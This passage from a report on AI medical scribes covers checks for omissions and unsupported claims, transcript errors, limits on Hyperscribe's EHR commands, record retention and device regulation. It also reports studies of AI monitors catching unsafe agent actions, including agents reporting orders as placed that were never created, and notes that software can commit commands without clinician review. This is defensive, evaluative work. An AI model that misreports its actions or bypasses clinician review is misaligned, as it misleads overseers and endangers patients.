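Software could use the links in reverse to highlight parts of the transcript that nothing in the note refers to. But a good note leaves out most of a conversation, including greetings, repetition and minor details, so most of the highlighted text would be unimportant. The software would also need a way to identify which facts matter.

Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline is designed to do this in four steps:

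1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest by importance.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The pipeline replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Answering these questions separately matters more than having the list. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave the whole note a single score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the pipeline with separate answers reached 0.786.

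The last step also has to use the individual answers, not just the overall coverage. A note that contains 37 of 38 facts has 97% coverage, even if the missing fact is a drug allergy. In the study, coverage averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, which is too small a gap for a useful cut-off.

With the rule in step 4, the pipeline caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Putting the whole procedure into one prompt, which tells a reasoning model to list the facts and then check them, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note ($0.046 compared with $0.45). But the pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the transcript, while the single prompt returns only a score, so the clinician has to reread everything to find what may be wrong.

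These rates come from notes with one planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran the methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census. Of these notes, 87 had a verified omission. Both methods caught more omissions on these notes but also raised many more false alarms. The table applies the rates from each test to 1,000 notes, assuming 15.4% have an omission, as in the census.

| Method and test notes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Notes with an omission caught, of 154 | Other notes flagged, of 846 |
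|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge, planted errors | 8.3% | 6.5% | 13 | 55 |
| Pipeline, planted errors | 24.6% | 2.7% | 38 | 23 |
| Single prompt, planted errors | 36.9% | 6.2% | 57 | 52 |
| Pipeline, commercial notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | 80 | 190 |
| Single prompt, commercial notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | 131 | 374 |
| Single prompt with a new cut-off, commercial notes | 32.2% | 5.2% | 50 | 44 |

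The single prompt with its original cut-off would flag about half of all notes, and clinicians would probably start ignoring the flags. With a new cut-off chosen on the commercial notes, it would flag fewer than one in ten notes but miss two-thirds of those with an omission. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off, using notes from its own scribe that someone has already checked.

Some of the false alarms on commercial notes are probably real omissions. The census panel found nothing wrong with those notes, but it applied a strict standard and upheld few candidate omissions. The evidence for the true alarms is stronger. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and a rough comparison of the wording suggests that in 34 of those 45 it identified the same missing fact as the panel.

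Both methods are poor at detecting a fact that is missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere. For example, a note might omit a penicillin allergy from the allergy list but mention it in the plan as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. The pipeline caught none of the 57 planted errors of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. In most cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a colleague who checks only the expected section, such as the allergy list, would miss it.

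Hyperscribe's structure might help with these errors, because software could check whether the draft has an Allergy command for each allergy in the fact list. A mention in the free text of the Plan wouldn't count. This check is untested, and Fox and colleagues' benchmark can't be used to test it because none of its notes has structured EHR fields.

Fact-by-fact checking is also poor at catching unsupported additions, because a note can contain every listed fact and still include an invented one. On added or altered content, the pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661, lower than all eight ordinary designs. A scribe therefore needs one check for transcript facts missing from the note and another for statements in the note that the transcript doesn't support.

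A person can also write the list of facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians named the key facts for hospital discharge summaries, and a panel of models checked whether each summary included them. The panel's chance-corrected agreement with the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This could work for a set of test cases, but writing a list for every visit might take a clinician as much work as writing the note.

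### Checking claims against the chart

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that starts from the note. A language model splits the text into short claims, and a search finds the most relevant facts in the patient's record. A judge then labels each claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason. In one example, an AI summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient had needed a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported".

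To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need over an hour to check the 30 claims in the septic shock example. Checking a short transcript should be faster than searching a hospital record, but few clinicians could check every sentence of every note.

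VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest from this that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority verdict removes some of individual clinicians' mistakes.

Suppose each clinician chooses correctly between two labels 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree on

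0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%

of statements. A majority of three is right 99.0% of the time, so another clinician with the same accuracy would agree with it on

0.94 × 0.990 + 0.06 × 0.010 = 93.1%

of statements. This is a simplification, since VeriFact uses three labels and some statements are hard for everyone. Still, it shows that VeriFact's 92.7% could mean that it is about as good as one clinician.

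Clinicians disagreed most about statements that at least one of them marked "Not Supported", which are the ones that matter most for finding errors. For short claims from AI-written summaries, overall agreement in these cases was only 34.0%. When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%, so the clinicians were probably almost never unanimous that a claim was unsupported. A tool can direct a clinician's attention to such claims, but the clinician will often have to make a judgement that colleagues would dispute.

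VeriFact would need changes before it could check a scribe's note. It compares text with the existing record, which doesn't yet include a symptom the patient first mentions during the visit. VeriFact would label that symptom "Not Addressed", the same label it might give to something the scribe made up. A version for scribes could search the transcript as well as the chart. It would still miss omissions, because it checks only claims that are in the note.

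### When the transcript is wrong

All the checks that use the transcript depend on it being right. In the census, one note listed cetirizine when the clinician had prescribed Cetraben. If the speech recogniser caused this error, the transcript also contains cetirizine. A link from the note would take the clinician to that word and appear to confirm the mistake. The fact-by-fact pipeline would put cetirizine on its list, find it in the note and flag nothing.

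The clinician might catch the error from the chart if the patient already uses Cetraben. For a new prescription, the chart lists neither product, so the clinician has to notice the wrong name from memory or play the recording.

Playing the audio helps only if it is the original recording. When Fox and colleagues ran the census, they considered speeding up their recordings to save time, but trimming the silences in a test led to a critical medication error, so they used unmodified audio at normal speed. If a scribe trims audio before transcribing it and keeps only the trimmed version, the clinician may not be able to hear what was said.

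When a line in the note matches the transcript, the clinician has no reason to play the recording, even if it is available, so errors that began in speech recognition may be the least likely to prompt a check. Software could mark words transcribed with low confidence, or transcribe the audio with a second recogniser and highlight drug names and doses that differ between the two transcripts. The comparison would miss errors that both recognisers make, but either method would direct the clinician to a few seconds of audio instead of the whole visit.

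## What does limiting the scribe to executable actions prevent?

A wrong entry can get past every check on the draft, so what the software can do with that entry also matters. Shah and colleagues argue that Hyperscribe's bounded action space, the 34 command types it can draft, limits risk. How much it limits risk depends on which command types exist, which are available for the patient, which values pass the EHR's checks and who can make a command final.

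### Limits on types, patients and values

Canvas Medical lists 34 command types for Hyperscribe. The list leaves out some actions that clinicians can take in Canvas themselves, such as approving a refill, reviewing a lab result and canceling a prescription, which all appear as commands on Canvas Medical's *Beta* page on its commands module. The language model therefore can't mark a worrying test result as reviewed, however badly it misreads a conversation.

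Some permitted commands can still do a lot of harm. RemoveAllergy, StopMedication and ResolveCondition take entries off the patient's current lists. A colleague may see and question an allergy that the scribe added by mistake, but a mistaken removal is harder to notice, and the next prescriber may get no warning.

The patient's chart further narrows the choice of command types, by rules that Shah and colleagues don't spell out. The EHR also checks the values in each command. Canvas stops a clinician from committing a Diagnose command for a condition the patient already has, and suggests an Assess command instead. It won't send a lab order if the patient has no address or the clinician has no NPI, the US identification number for healthcare providers. A prescription can list at most two conditions as reasons for the drug, and electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs have a maximum number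 of refills.

These checks catch duplicates and orders that the receiving organisation couldn't process but, like a schema, they don't compare the command with the conversation.

### From draft to strikethrough

In one consultation in the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the scribe's note listed both as issued prescriptions. If Hyperscribe made the same mistake, the note would contain two draft Prescription commands.

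According to Canvas Medical's *Commands Overview*, the clinician can edit a command or click an X to delete it while it is a draft. But a clinician who doesn't notice the extra antibiotic in time may send both prescriptions to the pharmacy.

Correcting a command after that takes more work because the clinician can't edit it, and has to mark it "entered in error" and create a new one. Canvas calls this "cumbersome and often annoying" and plans to automate it. The old command stays in the note with a line through it, so later readers can see both the mistake and the correction.

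The strikethrough corrects the chart, but the pharmacy may already have the second antibiotic ready. Canvas has a separate Cancel Prescription command, still in beta, but Hyperscribe can't draft it. Printed copies can also differ from the screen, because some print templates leave out struck-through commands. Another clinic might receive one copy of the note with two antibiotics, then a later copy with one and no explanation of the change.

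The command's audit history also doesn't show how long the wrong entry stood in the chart. It shows when someone created the command, but after that Canvas stores only the time of the last edit, so when a clinician strikes out a command, the time of the strike-out replaces the time of the commit. An investigator would need Canvas's separate change history to find out how long the entry stood.

Some commands don't need a commit. The table combines information from the overview and Canvas Medical's *Writing Commands Over HTTP*, a guide for developers whose software writes to the chart.

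| Command | Final step |
|---|---|
| Allergy, Assess, Diagnose, Plan | Commit |
| Prescribe, Refill, Lab Order | Send |
| Imaging Order, Refer | Delegate or sign |
| Reason for Visit | None |
| History of Present Illness | Commit in the developer guide, none in the overview |

The disagreement in the last row matters because the history of present illness (the account of the patient's symptoms) is one of the longest passages a scribe writes. If it has no commit step, a clinician approves it only by signing the whole note.

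### Can software commit a command without a clinician?

Canvas's platform lets software commit a command without a clinician reviewing it. According to the developer guide, a new command stays a draft by default, but software can commit it in the same request that creates it. Canvas recommends this only for entries that nobody needs to check, such as a reading from a device. Canvas Medical's *Batch Originate Commands* describes a tool that inserts many commands at once, always as drafts, but its sample code then commits each draft immediately, with no step for a clinician to review it.

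Software can also send orders. The sample program in the developer guide accepts a "send" request for prescriptions and lab orders from any logged-in staff member, though Canvas may apply further checks at that point. Developers can add stricter rules, such as accepting requests only from the note's author. If they don't, any staff member can write any command to any open note.

The name on a command doesn't prove that the person read it, because the chart lists the clinician's name even when software acts through their login session. If the software uses a shared key instead, the chart lists "Canvas Bot", which at least shows that no particular person was responsible.

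The clinician's review of each command therefore depends on how Hyperscribe uses Canvas, because Canvas itself doesn't enforce it. Canvas instructs Hyperscribe users to review and commit every command. Hyperscribe's code is public, so a customer can check that it never commits anything on its own, and should check again after changing the code or installing other software that writes to the chart.

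### Permitted actions can still be wrong

Shah and colleagues write that the bounded action space reduces risk by "avoiding the introduction of entirely novel error categories". This claim is fair when the comparison is with an agent that has unrestricted access to the EHR, which could make changes nobody had planned for. It is much weaker when the comparison is with an ordinary free-text scribe, which can write that a patient has no allergies but can't remove an allergy from the list or prepare a prescription for the wrong drug.

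New kinds of error can also come from misunderstanding the conversation. In the census, scribes recorded a withdrawn thumb splint, an error that fitted none of the published categories. Those scribes were only writing notes, but Hyperscribe could make the same mistake with a permitted action because it has a Perform command for procedures.

A permitted action can have the wrong content. In another census consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg four times a day, half the intended dose. Both are normal doses, so a check for plausible values would accept either.

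The action can also come at the wrong time. In 32 of the census findings, from 11 consultations and all three scribes, a scribe recorded a planned test as already done. In another 14, from four consultations, a scribe recorded an option as a prescription or order. Command types might help with the first problem, since a clinician can see whether the draft is an order for a scan or a record of a completed procedure. They help less with the second, because a draft prescription looks the same whether the clinician decided on it or was only considering it.

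The strict reviewers in the census upheld only 4.5% of the candidate errors in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest share of any category. That strictness makes some sense for prose, where "start amoxicillin" might be shorthand for a plan the clinician and patient had discussed. But a pharmacy receives only the prescription, without the discussion, so the strict count may understate how much these errors matter once a scribe drafts orders.

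The action may also be for the wrong patient. The sample code for Canvas's batch tool fetches the last note in the database and puts its commands there. It is only a demonstration, but a developer who copied that line into a busy clinic's software could put valid commands in another patient's chart. The unexplained fault that Shah and colleagues give as an example, in which one patient's data ended up with another's, could also happen without any forbidden action.

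### Which wrong actions can software catch?

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this with MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in which an AI agent looks up results, records measurements and places orders in a simulated EHR. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one error. The wrong-patient errors used identifiers of other patients in the dataset, and the incorrect codes were themselves valid.

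A rule-based program and six open-weight language models then looked for the errors. The program checked, among other things, that the agent had the right patient, had looked up the necessary lab result before ordering, and had followed the dosing rule. The last column shows how often most of the six models flagged a run.

| Error | Number | Caught by rules | Caught by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
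| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Necessary lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but missing | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
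| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the two methods caught 97%. The rules missed every wrong code, and the models were worst at detecting reported values that contradicted the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the models' explanations for "safe" verdicts and found that nine mentioned the contradiction but passed the run anyway.

The models also needed the full run, including the EHR's responses, to tell faulty runs from correct ones. Given only the agent's final answer, they did no better than chance and flagged 56% of correct runs. Given the full run, individual models flagged between 1% and 14% of correct runs. Even then, if one run in a hundred were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest model's warnings would be right. MedGemma, a medically trained model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none.

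The rules would probably work less well in a consultation. Each MedAgentBench task specifies what the agent should do, so a program can work out the correct patient, test and dose in advance. For a scribe, the correct dose is usually whatever the clinician said, so a program would have to interpret the transcript before it could apply a rule. We also can't tell from the study how many false alarms the rules would raise, because Ghafouri used a run as a correct example only if it had already passed the rules.

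A short list of actions doesn't guarantee safe choices. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for general-practice agents, has only six types of action and gives credit for holding back when acting would be unsafe. Leading models with high diagnostic accuracy still broke its safety rules in more than half of the high-risk cases.

### The same conversation can produce different orders

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. With a setting that allows some random variation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 the code, value or dose changed.

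Even with much less randomness, Llama's orders differed in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any orders. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, never changed the clinical content of its orders, but it sometimes sent them to the wrong place on the server or left them out. Both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, so these rates may not apply to the large commercial models in Hyperscribe.

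Pass rates can hide this kind of variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures even though the orders differed between runs. Shah and colleagues generated five notes per case with each of two vendors' models, so they could check Hyperscribe's consistency by comparing the orders in those notes.

### What happens to information that fits no command?

Structured entries let software find overdue tests or warn about a drug interaction. Narrative text is better for recording why a clinician made a decision and how sure they were. A scribe limited to commands has to record both kinds of information in the same predefined fields.

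None of Hyperscribe's 34 command types represents a treatment that the clinician has offered but not chosen. In the antibiotics example, a Prescription would overstate what happened, and omitting both drugs would lose the discussion. The choice probably fits best in the free-text Plan. Conditional advice has the same problem. In one census consultation, the clinician said that sudden weight gain called for urgent contact, but the note attached it to the instruction to book a routine appointment. A FollowUp command could easily record the appointment without the warning.

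Clinicians using Hyperscribe complained about missing detail. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments, and the most common theme, with 42 comments, was failure to produce adequate commands. Short assessments and plans were one of the two main concerns. One clinician, who usually writes the assessment and plan together, said "the plans have been too brief". Positive comments were mostly about narrative sections, especially the history of present illness and the mental status examination.

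This feedback doesn't show that the structure caused the problem, because a free-text scribe can also write a short plan. Complaints about plans also nearly disappeared after a November 2025 release that changed how Hyperscribe detected instructions, revised its schemas and let users customise its prompts. Another 18 comments were about the general level of detail. Some clinicians found the text too compressed, while others said it was almost a transcription.

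Free text can express nuance that executable actions can't, but the limits on those actions don't cover it. The scribe can still write in the Plan that the clinician examined the patient's abdomen when they didn't, or recommend a drug the patient is allergic to. The software won't act on that text, but a nurse or another doctor might.

An order can also end up as text in the note. In Canvas's sample code for the batch tool, one Plan contains the text "Order labs for lipid panel" and another has an instruction to schedule a follow-up in three months, although Canvas has commands for both. If a scribe did the same with a lab order, the note would look complete but the laboratory would not receive the order.

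### How other scribes handle orders

Berta, the Alberta scribe, produces only text, and the physician fills in each order form, but drafting orders is no longer unusual for a scribe. Abridge (2026) announced in June that its product produces orders as well as notes and billing codes, all for the clinician to review. The product works inside EHRs from other companies, including Epic, Oracle Health and athenahealth, and more than 300 health systems use it. The announcement doesn't specify the types of order or the checks on them, so a buyer would have to ask about both, and whether any order can go out without a clinician's approval.

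### How well do models find and place orders?

The order-extraction competition described by Corbeil and colleagues used 100 test consultations with 255 medication, imaging, lab and follow-up orders. The winning team averaged 60.2 out of 100 across the four scored fields, and the runner-up, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 60.1.

The winner scored 81.5 for the type of order, out of a possible 81.8, which was its score for finding the right orders. Once it had found an order, it almost always chose the right type. Most of its mistakes were in deciding whether there was an order and in describing it, and a fixed list of types does little to prevent either. Hyperscribe has to choose among 34 types, which is harder, but newer models would probably score better than these 2025 ones.

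Scores on MedAgentBench have risen quickly. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* lists the first results, in which the best model completed 69.67% of the tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) gives 98.0% for GPT-4.1 in a second version that added a memory. In July, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for a new healthcare model and 93.7% for the strongest leading model in its comparison.

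Before further training, the model behind *Cura 1T* often chose the right action but left out a required field or used the wrong code, and the server rejected the order. Hyperscribe's schema checks should catch the missing fields. The original MedAgentBench can miss such failures because it never carries out an agent's orders and reports success if the request is readable JSON. Bellibatlu and colleagues found orders that the benchmark had reported to the agent as successful but the real server would have rejected.

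Models with high average scores can also fail at particular orders. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) used a later version with 508 tasks. GPT-5.5 looked up the patient's age correctly every time, but it failed all 14 tasks that required an order for intravenous magnesium, as did four of the other five models. The paper classes these as tasks that depend on knowing the exact format, so the failures are little evidence of poor clinical judgement. A hospital should still look at results for each type of order, since a scribe that handles referrals well may fail on infusions.

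Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write up the result, which takes an average of 27 steps. The graders check the orders in the EHR. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on every one of three attempts. Open-source models reached at most 18.7%.

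These are spring 2026 models, so newer ones may do better. A scribe's job is also easier in one respect. About half of the failures in *PhysicianBench* were in clinical reasoning, which a scribe mostly doesn't have to do because the clinician makes the decisions.

Another 19% of the failures occurred in placing the orders. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models and found that the agent had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order. A scribe can make this mistake even when the clinician has decided everything. Software could check for it by listing the orders mentioned in the Plan and confirming that each has a matching command, which would catch a lipid panel that appears only in the text. Because the Plan is free text, a language model would have to make that list and distinguish orders the clinician has decided on from those they are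 still considering.

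## Which recordings and logs have to be kept, and who requires it?

An investigator needs the recording, the transcript and the stage logs to trace an error to the stage where it occurred. Those files also hold everything the patient said, including remarks the clinician chose to leave out of the note. In one visit that led to a complaint about Hyperscribe, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems. Her clinician can keep that out of the chart, but any recording of the visit still contains it, possibly without her father's knowledge.

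Removing names doesn't make a recording anonymous. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) quotes a warning from Ontario's privacy commissioner that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" a voice, because speaker-recognition software can infer the speaker's identity.

Privacy also affects what gets into the record. For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), YouGov polled 4,039 adults in April. Of these, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. One patient, who found out later that a scribe had been running, told Healthwatch that they would have shared less with the GP if they had known. Information that a patient withholds will not appear in any log.

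### What health systems keep now

Some health systems delete the recording and transcript soon after the clinician finishes the note. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and Schwamm, 2025) reports a study of Abridge's scribe at six US health systems in 2024. Clinicians could read the transcript and play the audio while they edited a draft. After they imported the text into the EHR, the original recordings and transcripts were deleted from Abridge's system. The researchers didn't need the recordings to measure burnout, which fell from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians after 30 days, but anyone studying errors in the notes would have needed them.

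Public health services have similar rules, according to Atiku. Royal Devon, an NHS trust, tells patients that deletion is automatic once the documentation is complete. NHS Scotland expects automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data. Manitoba's health authority tells clinics to set retention to 30 days.

After deletion, an investigator still has the signed note, the EHR's change history, any orders, and whatever the patient and clinician remember. Whether that is enough depends on the error. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, summarises three cases from a Guardian report of 31 August on Healthwatch England's warning:

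- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had nerve damage. The original result can settle this case without a recording.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The prescribing history can confirm that the entry is wrong. Only the recording and transcript can show whether the speech recogniser misheard another word or the language model made it up.
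- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Without a recording, the investigator has to rely on the patient's memory and the consultant's.

A hospital can also look for the same mistake in other notes, or play scripted consultations to the scribe and see if the mistake recurs. The scripted test works only if the product hasn't changed. Atiku notes that NHS testers in south-west England found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because the suppliers kept updating their algorithms.

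A 30-day retention limit helps if someone notices the error within 30 days. A patient who reads the note that evening might, but a doctor who first checks the allergy list six months later will be too late.

### What each retention choice preserves

Hospitals don't have to choose between keeping everything and deleting everything.

| What the hospital keeps | What an investigator can still find | What an investigator loses | What a data breach exposes |
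|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, transcript and stage logs, for a fixed period | The source of most errors, including omissions and misheard words | Everything, once the period ends | The whole conversation and the patient's voice |
| Only the quotation behind each entry | Whether the transcript supported the entry | Omissions, misheard words and the surrounding conversation | Selected remarks, many of them already in the note |
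| Transcript and stage logs, without audio | Errors in instruction detection and later stages | Proof of what people actually said | The whole conversation in writing |

Keeping only quotations protects privacy most, but it doesn't help reviewers find what the note left out. It can also make a wrong entry look right if the clinician changed their mind later in the conversation, as in the lisinopril example.

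Keeping logs without audio protects the patient's voice but little else. Hyperscribe's audit logs include each prompt, and the prompt for instruction detection has to contain the conversation, so a clinic that deletes its transcripts but keeps those logs still has a record of what was said. If the clinic also removes the prompts and responses, only timings and status codes remain, and these were almost useless for locating faults in Zhu and Pu's tests.

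If a clinic keeps each recording for a fixed period, the number of exposed conversations grows in proportion to that period. A clinic that records 100 visits each working day holds about 2,100 recordings if it keeps them for 30 days, and about 25,000 if it keeps them for a year. To choose a period, the clinic could check how many days after the visit each past complaint about its notes arrived.

A recording can help either side in a lawsuit. It might prove that the doctor stated the right dose and the scribe wrote the wrong one, or that the doctor made the mistake. The stored draft could also show that the error was on the screen when the doctor signed. In US federal courts, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant material, so a routine deletion schedule needs a way to pause deletion for individual visits.

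Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, patients have a right of access to audio, transcripts, notes and summaries. When a patient makes a request, the hospital has to pause deletion and respond within a month. A patient who asks after the other files have been deleted gets only the note, even if they are disputing what it says.

A hospital would probably do best to keep everything for a short period, hold the files from any visit that someone has questioned, and keep a small random sample for longer to audit the scribe. At 25,000 visits a year, a 2% sample is 500 visits. If 31% of those notes had an error, the hospital would know its overall error rate to within about four percentage points. But the sample would include only one in fifty of the visits that later led to a complaint, so the hospital would still need to keep everything for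 the short period. It would also need to tell patients that it might keep their recordings for longer.

### What official guidance asks for

Atiku analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health organisations, 13 of which deal directly with scribes. Those 13 agree most clearly that a clinician must check the output, and they describe this check as the central safeguard. But they generally don't specify whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript or the audio, and few state how long a careful review should take.

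Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction" because everyone treats the scribe's text as a draft until a clinician approves it, whether or not the clinician has time to check it properly. Atiku selected and coded the documents alone, so the analysis is more reliable on what guidance contains than on how common each rule is.

NHS England requires clinicians to check and correct every output before it enters the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the output. After sign-off, the hospital may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

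Monitoring is also compulsory in practice. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to prepare a safety case and a hazard log, audit their clinical documentation, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An audit that compares notes with what people said needs the files that the hospital may delete. The hospital can keep them if it chooses to use the exception for monitoring. NHS England sets no retention period for this purpose but suggests asking suppliers how long they keep each type of data.

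A hospital that keeps recordings should also change what it tells patients. Clinicians who follow NHS England's sample script promise that the recording will be deleted once they have checked the notes.

The rules on correction depend on what the hospital has kept. If it has deleted the recording and transcript, correcting the note is enough. If it still has them, NHS England doesn't expect the hospital to edit them, but the hospital has to mark the inaccurate information so that nobody reuses it. For a scribe with stored layers, this suggests leaving a wrong instruction in the log as evidence and attaching a warning. While a patient's challenge is under review, the patient can ask the hospital to restrict the data, which means keeping it without using it.

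*Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a Digital Rights Watch report that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use scribes. Australia's national safety commission holds clinicians responsible for the accuracy of the summaries. Atiku reports that the commission warns that scribes can invent a diagnosis or confuse "medication" with "mediation". Under a separate information sheet from the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, the clinician must confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Atiku gives examples of specific deletion rules from Britain and Canada, but none from Australia.

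In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, sets no retention period for medical records and mostly leaves that to the states. It gives patients a right of access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. That right may not cover a transcript that the clinic deletes after the note is signed, but a clinic that consults old transcripts when planning care would find it hard to argue that they are exempt. HIPAA also requires systems that hold patient data to record activity, such as who opened a transcript, but these records don't replace stage logs.

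**European Union.** The GDPR, the general data protection law, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, but sets no fixed number of days. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a minimum period for high-risk systems. These systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A scribe would most likely be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed outside certification. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a buyer should check which of them apply.

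### When does a scribe become a medical device?

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, set out its current position for Great Britain. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a product is a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, judging by its instructions, labelling and marketing. Software is not a device if it transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, or if it turns the conversation into structured entries, including medication lists and order sets, for a clinician to confirm.

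The MHRA's guidance is more permissive than earlier NHS positions. In April 2025, NHS England said that scribes using generative AI to write summaries were likely to be medical devices. In July 2025, NHS Scotland wanted such products registered as at least Class I, the lowest-risk group. Atiku describes both positions but finished searching for documents in May 2026, before the MHRA published its guidance.

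Drafting orders alone therefore doesn't make a scribe a device. Who decided on the order matters more. The table applies the MHRA's examples to a scribe like Hyperscribe.

| What the scribe does | Closest MHRA example | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a blood test the clinician asked for, and waits for confirmation | Structured entries for order sets | No |
| Adds a code for high blood pressure because the clinician prescribed lisinopril, though nobody named the condition | Code suggestions, but only for terms people said aloud | Unclear |
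| Suggests a blood test nobody mentioned | Summary with "generated insights" | Yes |
| Sends a test the clinician asked for, without confirmation | Software that chooses tests and orders them on its own | Unclear, because this scribe didn't choose the test |

A small software change could move a product to another row. Canvas's platform lets developers commit commands automatically, so removing the confirmation step may take only a few lines of code. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider a product's status after every change. If the product becomes a device in Class IIa or above, an approved outside body has to certify it.

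Marketing can matter as much as function in deciding whether a scribe is a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries is a device only because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar technologies could face different rules because of how companies sell them, and that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

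The complaint is partly justified, because device status brings duties that would help trace errors. NHS England notes that device manufacturers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For scribes without device status, hospitals depend more on their own reporting. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has begun investigating scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's concern that routes for reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough" to show that anyone is spotting new risks.

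The UK rules may change again. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations from an independent commission on AI in healthcare.

US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including software that serves as an electronic patient record. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, if clinicians can independently review the basis for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such software on 6 January 2026. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the FDA will now refrain from enforcing device rules in more cases where software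 offers a single suitable recommendation.

The FDA's position on scribes is less definite than the MHRA's. The agency has previously treated some clinical documentation functions as administrative support, but it is unclear how far this extends, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Drafting an order the clinician dictated looks like documentation, while suggesting a different drug looks like a recommendation. A link to the transcript wouldn't be enough to explain that suggestion, because the transcript shows what people said and not why the drug is suitable.

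### Who is responsible for a signed note?

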